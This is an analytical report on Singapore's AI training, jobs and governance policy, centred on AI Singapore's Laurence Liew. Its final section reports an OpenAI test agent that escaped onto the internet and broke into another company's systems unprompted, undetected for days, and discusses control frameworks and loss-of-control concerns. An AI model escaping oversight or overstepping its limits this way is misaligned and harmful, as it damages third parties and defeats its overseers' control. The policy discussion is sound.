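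AISG's own practice is more mixed. With Enterprise Singapore, a government agency, it has funded up to half the cost of a year's Microsoft Copilot licences for small and medium-sized firms, in a package that includes training from Microsoft. The subsidy fits Liew's views on adoption, since AISG advises beginners to buy ready-made products. It fits his views on training less well, because firms learn one company's assistant from that company and after a year have to decide whether to pay full price or switch.

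AIxTech, a newer scheme that AISG lists under its Innovation pillar, partly deals with this. It trains technology workers on several companies' coding tools, including Claude, Codex, Gemini and GitHub Copilot, according to GovInsider's *AI training initiative for tech professionals to include final-year students* (2026). The organisers plan to update the selection regularly. People who have used four such tools are more likely to notice what they have in common, though they may still not understand how the tools work.

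Leslie Teo, Liew's counterpart on the products side, directs his complaint about certified users at public training as much as at vendors' courses. About 606,000 people took part in SkillsFuture, the national scheme of subsidised courses, in 2025. But Teo told Bloomberg, in an interview carried by The Star, that the material can be years out of date when it reaches a classroom because officials have to design, approve and roll out each course. He wants the government to treat early-career training as a public good, because companies are cutting back on training for new hires.

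Teo and Liew agree on most of this. AIAP addresses the complaint about speed rather well, since its mentors can bring in new techniques and research papers as they go. But it is much smaller than SkillsFuture, which reached about 1,500 times as many people in one year as AIAP had trained in eight.

Liew and Teo differ mainly in emphasis. Liew's levels separate the many people who use AI from the few who build it, while Teo argues in a 2026 article for The Business Times that everyone should learn to build with AI, because people become capable by building. Teaching everyone to build is more realistic than it was in 2018. An accountant can now describe a small program to a coding assistant and have it running the same afternoon, which makes the line between Liew's levels harder to draw. But the accountant still has to judge whether the program is correct, so Liew seems right to insist on fundamentals.

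### Whether AI takes the junior jobs

Liew used to end his AI for Everyone workshops with two slides, according to The Peak. The first read "You will be replaced by AI", and the second read "You will be replaced by your peers who use AI." The second message is hopeful because it implies that anyone who learns the tools can keep up.

Employers' expectations in 2026 support part of this. Koh (2026) reports in *Fixing the 'bottom rung'* that companies once hired junior software developers to write routine code but now expect them to check AI-written code for security, logic and business fit. Jobs in finance and marketing have changed in a similar way. Someone who refuses to use AI will struggle to get these jobs.

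But learning the tools only protects a worker if the job still exists. "Junior employees are cheap. AI is cheaper, though," Teo said in March. If a senior developer with a coding assistant can do what used to take the developer and two juniors, the juniors could lose out even if they were just as good with the tools. Liew's slide would still be literally true, since a colleague who uses AI would have replaced them.

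The employment figures do not show how often this happens. The share of new university graduates in full-time permanent work fell from 79.4 per cent in 2024 to 74.4 per cent in 2025. Among data science and analytics graduates at NUS, who presumably know AI better than most of their peers, full-time employment fell from 80 to 75 per cent. That counts against the idea that AI skills are enough protection. But the two falls are about the same size, which suggests a weak job market more than a problem specific to technical workers. In early 2026 the Ministry of Manpower's *Oral Answer to PQ on Impact of AI on fresh graduate hiring* (2026) described graduate employment as broadly stable over the decade, with cyclical fluctuations. However, the employment figures above are for 2025, and AI has become much better at writing code since then.

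By October the government sounded more concerned. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong warned that new hires often learn from the routine work AI will replace, and said companies should not automate that learning away (Devaraj, 2026, *S’pore seeks to be a better society enabled by AI*). He asked employers to train and mentor juniors more deliberately. IMDA is leading a scheme to give 3,000 students year-long internships over three years. Natasha Choy of NTUC Youth, the youth wing of the national trade union body, told Koh that longer internships without real learning could end up replacing entry-level jobs.

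AIAP already offers much of what Wong is asking for, with a real project, a full-time team and a mentor in the same room. But Liew's plan for expanding it would mean fewer mentors per apprentice. In the August 2023 article he described Ask Kevin!, an assistant built on a language model and named after the head of AIAP, whom everyone went to with technical questions. It would help engineers mark applicants' tests and give apprentices immediate feedback, so that each mentor could handle 12 to 18 apprentices instead of 4 to 6. Liew accused large organisations of using generative AI as an excuse to stop hiring, and said AISG would use the technology to grow.

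The assistant was in beta at the time, so the threefold increase was a forecast. A mentor who divides an eight-hour day equally among five apprentices has 96 minutes for each, but only 32 minutes each with fifteen. For apprentices to get as much help as before, the assistant would have to take over about two-thirds of what mentors did. It may well manage that for fixing broken code and answering questions about software tools, and current models are far better at both than anything AISG had in 2023.

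The remaining third is hard to compress. An apprentice also has to learn when to distrust a plausible result, or how to tell a customer that the data will not support what they want. The Straits Times' *AI adoption is just half the battle. Is it improving workers’ capabilities?* (2026) describes an adult educator who had AI write a lesson plan in minutes and then had to rewrite much of it to suit her mid-career learners. She could do this because she already knew how to teach. Apprentices are still acquiring that kind of judgment, and they probably need more of a mentor's time for it than they did in 2023, because employers now hire juniors largely to check what AI produces.

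## Responsible AI and how Singapore should handle risk

Liew wants companies to treat responsible AI as a selling point. He told The Place Brand Observer that Singapore's governance frameworks aim to make it "a competitive feature, not a compliance burden". A hospital choosing between two AI suppliers, for example, should prefer the one that can show how it tested its system. In *Can AI Strengthen Public Institutions Without Undermining Trust?* he calls Singapore's lack of a general AI law "deliberate" and describes the country's approach as "interoperable, not parochial", meaning that a company's work to follow Singapore's guidelines should also count abroad.

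### From retraining to regulation

Liew wrote almost nothing about responsible AI in his early work. His essay in AI Singapore's *SGP 4.0* (2018) first appeared in a volume of advice for Singapore's next generation of political leaders. In it, he warned that AI would transform the compact between government and people, and that its challenges "may break our society and country" if leaders did not address them. He was thinking mostly of white-collar job losses.

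Liew's main remedy was to pay people to retrain. He compared Singapore's subsidised courses and stipends to a limited universal basic income that people receive only if they agree to learn something. He also wanted universities and research institutes to release software under open-source licences instead of charging Singaporean companies royalties for work taxpayers had already funded. He asked political leaders to let public agencies experiment, fail and take chances on local start-ups.

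In *SGP 4.0*, the editor, Gillian Koh (2018), summarised Liew's recommendations as open source, boldness and near-universal training. None of his remedies is a rule about how companies should build, test or use AI. If anything, Liew thought the government was too cautious. He complained that it had only recently embraced open source and that Singapore had lost its edge in electronic payments and digital courts.

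Liew probably came to AI governance through his work on standards. The AI Technical Committee, which he used to chair, contributed to two publications in 2021: an international collection of AI use cases and a Singaporean guide to defending AI systems against attack. Both appear in Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a legal guide by the Singapore law firm Drew & Napier. By 2024 Liew was telling audiences about a new qualification that would help Singapore prepare for AI regulation.

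He went a little further in his July 2025 webinar. According to a summary by NIICE, which hosted it, he said that regulation and standards enable people to be more innovative, and that a country might adopt a more AI-specific law in future. He also wanted government, industry and academia to work together on the subject. It is unclear from the summary whether he meant Singapore.

These remarks are consistent with calling the absence of a general law deliberate, because a government can choose not to legislate now and still do so later. That is also the official position in Singapore's national AI strategy, which says the government will legislate where necessary, "thoughtfully and in concert with others".

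Liew seems to have kept his earlier views and added governance to them. In 2018 he wanted agencies to take more risks with technology. Now he also wants organisations to show that they have managed those risks, largely because he thinks doing so will help them adopt more AI.

### The tools he relies on

The government published the Model AI Governance Framework, a voluntary guide for companies, in 2019 and revised it in 2020. It recommends that companies make AI decisions explainable, transparent and fair, and keep human well-being central. Further frameworks followed for generative AI in 2024 and for AI agents in January 2026.

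Agents needed their own guide because they plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. An organisation has to decide what an agent may do, as well as how to explain its output. The 2026 framework recommends limiting agents' powers, requiring human approval at important points and keeping people accountable, according to *A ‘human in the loop’ isn’t enough* (2026), a Straits Times opinion article by the AI researcher Roy Lee and a co-author.

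AI Verify, which the government launched in 2022, lets companies check their AI systems against eleven principles. Its software tests fairness, explainability and robustness, and process checks cover what software cannot measure. For a model that approves loans, a fairness test might compare how often the model rejects men and women who would have repaid. A process check might require a record of who approved the model and why.

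Companies can run AI Verify on their own systems, which limits how much a customer should trust the results. The government is trying to fix this with a programme to accredit independent testers, which Josephine Teo (2026) announced in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*. The programme responds to companies asking whom they can trust to test their AI. Teo also called safety "a vital aspect of our value proposition", which is very close to Liew's position.

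ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI, whereas AI Verify covers individual AI systems. The standard addresses matters such as who is responsible for AI and how the organisation assesses risks and corrects problems, and an outside auditor can certify an organisation against it. Singapore adopted the text unchanged as a national standard in 2024 and added an annex that describes AI Verify as one possible testing tool. Liew says Changi Airport Group was among the first organisations in the world to be certified. The certificate is evidence that the group has a sound way of managing AI, but it does not mean that an auditor tested every model the group uses.

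The last tool is a professional qualification called Chartered AI Engineer. In his 2024 slides, Liew describes it as "Getting ready for AI regulation" and for the certification of AI products. An association for AIAP graduates runs it, and foreigners can apply.

The slides do not explain how the qualification would fit into regulation, but it could work like licensing in other kinds of engineering. Many countries require a licensed engineer to sign a building's structural plans and take responsibility for them. If Singapore ever required something similar for AI in hospitals, for example, it would already have some qualified people. For now, Singapore has no general AI law to require such a signature, so the title's value depends mostly on what employers think of it.

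### One test for three sets of rules

Liew says an organisation using AI Verify is "simultaneously aligning to Singapore, US, and EU expectations". The claim holds for Singapore almost by definition, because the government designed AI Verify around its own principles.

The American part is also reasonable. In October 2023 Singapore mapped AI Verify to the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and in May 2025 it added a mapping to NIST's guidance on generative AI. A mapping is a table that shows where two frameworks' requirements correspond. A company that has documented its fairness tests for one framework can reuse the documents for the other. But NIST's framework is voluntary too, so following it does not establish that a company complies with American law.

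The European part is the weakest. Liew also mentions a mapping to ISO standards, and the one Chambers and Partners list is to ISO/IEC 42001. That is an international standard, whereas the EU has a binding law.

A Singaporean company that sells software in Germany for sorting job applications is providing a high-risk system under the EU AI Act. Article 73 requires the provider of such a system to report a serious incident to the authorities, in most cases within 15 days of becoming aware of it. Serious incidents include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so if the company discovered that its software had been illegally rejecting women, it could well have to report this.

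AI Verify might have helped the company find the problem before it sold the software. Under a management system that meets ISO/IEC 42001, someone would probably be responsible for dealing with it. But the company would still have to file the report on time, and the mapping would not be a defence if it failed to.

Liew said "expectations" rather than "law", and the three jurisdictions do expect many of the same things. AI Verify is a sensible place for an exporter to start, but it doesn't replace checking what the EU requires.

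Liew also hopes that Singapore's governance will become credible enough "to be exported as a standard". This depends on whether other countries accept tests done in Singapore. In *Assurance as Infrastructure* (2026), the law professor Lim says that work on mutual recognition with the United States is well under way, but that it is unclear whether Southeast Asia will have similar arrangements. If each country in the region demands its own audit, companies will pay for much the same test several times, and governance will become the compliance burden that Liew wants to avoid. A regional digital trade agreement, due for signature in late 2026, could help if its final text covers AI testing.

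### Shadow AI

Testing and certification also do little about tools that an organisation doesn't know its staff are using. Liew calls this shadow AI and considers it an increasingly important obstacle in government. In his view, the risk with public servants and AI is that "they use it without governance", not that they avoid it.

An officer who decides appeals for housing assistance might save time by pasting an applicant's letter, including his medical details, into her personal chatbot account and asking for a summary. If the summary left out his disability, she might reject the appeal. The file would contain only the letter and her decision, so if the applicant complained, the agency would have trouble finding out what went wrong. It also wouldn't know that confidential data had left its systems, or whether her colleagues were doing the same.

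A ban would probably not work well, since the officer found the chatbot useful. The agency would do better to provide an approved tool that is good enough for the job and tell staff what data they may enter. It should also record when AI contributed to a decision, and have someone compare a sample of summaries with the original letters.

Pair, Singapore's approved chatbot for public officers, had more than 11,000 users across over 100 agencies within two months, according to Chambers and Partners. That is a good sign, although officers who use Pair might also use unapproved chatbots.

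Checking becomes much harder when AI makes many decisions. The Straits Times article contrasts an employee who oversees 10 AI decisions a day with one who oversees 10,000. In an eight-hour day, the second employee would have less than three seconds for each. Requiring approval for everything would not solve this, because people who receive hundreds of requests a day will start to approve them without thinking. Lee and his co-author would let an assistant spend $20 on stationery by itself but want it to ask before spending $20,000.

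They also want organisations to be able to detect when an AI system exceeds its limits and to recover safely. A hospital, for example, could take such a system offline, send its cases back to clinicians and review its recent decisions before restarting it. The clinicians would need the authority to stop the system and practice in taking over its cases. Like readiness as Liew describes it, this kind of recovery depends more on people and procedures than on the model.

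### Whether voluntary guidance is enough

Manoj Harjani makes the main objection to Singapore's approach in *Where Is Singapore's AI Regulation Headed?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2025). Singapore relies mostly on existing laws and voluntary guidelines, and he thinks it is unclear whether these are enough for the riskier uses of AI. He is particularly worried about deliberate attacks, such as fooling the face recognition that controls access to a building or the system that steers a self-driving car. Such attacks are hard to detect, and he thinks people have paid too little attention to them.

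Voluntary testing is weak here because a supplier that skips the tests saves money, while much of the harm from an attack falls on other people. The suppliers that volunteer are also likely to be those that were already careful. Liew would presumably answer that customers will reward careful suppliers. That may work for a bank with its own technical staff, but a pedestrian has no say in which self-driving system a taxi company buys.

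Lim replies, in effect, that Singapore has more binding rules than its lack of an AI law suggests. Voluntary testing supplements existing laws, and parliament can act quickly when it finds a gap. In late 2024 it took about five weeks to pass a ban on deepfakes of election candidates. Some of the most dangerous uses already have their own rules. Suppliers must register medical devices that use machine learning before anyone uses them, and road traffic law covers trials of self-driving vehicles.

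Lim also points to Singapore's record of enforcement. Regulators imposed S$1 million in penalties in the SingHealth case and S$27.45 million on nine financial institutions in 2025. These penalties are good evidence that regulators are willing to punish companies, but weaker evidence that existing laws suit AI, because the SingHealth case was about stolen patient records and the financial penalties were about money laundering controls. Enforcement over AI itself has so far mainly involved courts reprimanding lawyers and litigants who relied on AI output without checking it.

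A 2020 case, *Quoine v B2C2*, better shows how far old law can apply to new technology. An oversight at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, led trading algorithms to buy Ethereum from B2C2 at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades and B2C2 sued. The Court of Appeal had to decide whether B2C2 had known about the mistake, which is difficult when software makes the contract. It looked at what B2C2's programmer had known and upheld the trades.

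This answer was workable because the algorithm always gave the same output for the same input, so its behaviour followed from what the programmer wrote. It is much less clear whose knowledge should count when an AI agent makes a deal that none of its developers could have predicted.

The company with the recruitment software illustrates another gap. If it sold the same product in Singapore, the employer using it would be responsible for any discrimination, since the manpower minister has said that employers must follow fair hiring guidelines whatever technology they use. But no general AI law requires the supplier to test the software beforehand or report a problem afterwards. A rejected applicant would first have to suspect that the software was unfair, and a single rejection is little evidence of that.

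Lim's reply is therefore convincing for medicine and banking, which already have specialist regulators, but less so for a product like this. Singapore could make testing compulsory for a few such uses without passing a general AI law. Liew prefers principles and industry-led adoption to "prescriptive regulation", but his remarks in the webinar suggest he might accept such a requirement.

### AI agents outside human control

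Lim concedes that Singapore's approach has trouble with failures in the underlying model and with attacks from abroad, where there may be no organisation in Singapore for a regulator to hold responsible. In a prominent example before his article appeared in August 2026, an agent that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and broke into another company's systems without being told to. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI's staff did not notice for days.

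In *National Day Rally 2026*, his main annual speech, Prime Minister Wong (2026) called such developments "unsettling" and promised that people would remain in control. In September he wrote on social media that AI "must always remain under human control and oversight", according to AsiaOne's *AI holds huge promise, but humans must stay in control* (2026). BNN Bloomberg's *Existential threats join bubble fears as AI mood sobers at Singapore forums* (2026) reports that in October the foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, said that "loss of control is a real threat" and that anyone who claimed absolute control over an autonomous agent did not know what they were talking about.

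This is a fairly large change in tone. A year earlier, Issues in Science and Technology had published Harjani's judgement that Singapore had "assiduously avoided" the debate about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. That was perhaps an overstatement. *A Shared Fate* (Kong, Harjani and Lim, 2019) reports that the government's Centre for Strategic Futures co-organised a workshop that discussed existential risks in September 2018, the same year as Liew's essay. In May 2025 Singapore's president, Tharman (2025), had also spoken at length in *Governing AI* about the race to build artificial general intelligence.

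Tharman's argument complicates the idea that responsible AI helps companies compete. He thinks the leading developers put speed ahead of safety because they expect large gains from being first. If so, caution would help companies that sell AI to wary customers but hurt those that build the most powerful models. Tharman found slowing AI down tempting but unrealistic, since some developers would take advantage of the others' restraint. He preferred to regulate AI sector by sector while building international coalitions.

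Web searches found no statement by Liew on loss of control, artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. He may have discussed these subjects somewhere less accessible, so this doesn't show what he thinks about them. The risks he does discuss are ones an organisation can manage itself, such as poor data, unmaintained systems, or staff using unapproved tools.

His tools would have done little for the company that OpenAI's agent attacked. The company wasn't running the agent, so it could have tested all its own AI and still been attacked. Ordinary cybersecurity would have been more useful. Singapore also has limited influence over how American companies test their models. Wong wants to build coalitions of countries and companies around practical safeguards, though he admits that common rules are getting harder to agree on because the major powers want to move faster than their rivals.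 *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*, by Truby at NUS, calls for a legal and diplomatic plan in case a superintelligence escapes human control, including who could legitimately negotiate with it on humanity's behalf.

Liew's concerns are more relevant to Singaporean organisations that run agents themselves. An employee who connects an unapproved agent to the company's email and payment accounts creates a worse kind of shadow AI, because the agent can send messages and spend money before anyone reviews its actions.

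In *Opening Address by Minister Josephine Teo at SID Digital & Tech Forum*, Teo urged companies to move beyond small trials of AI agents, while acknowledging that safety measures were "not yet fully designed for agent-enabled systems". She was somewhat reassured that organisations will depend on people for a long time yet. Companies that follow her advice will need staff who can notice when an agent is misbehaving, which OpenAI's staff reportedly failed to do for days.
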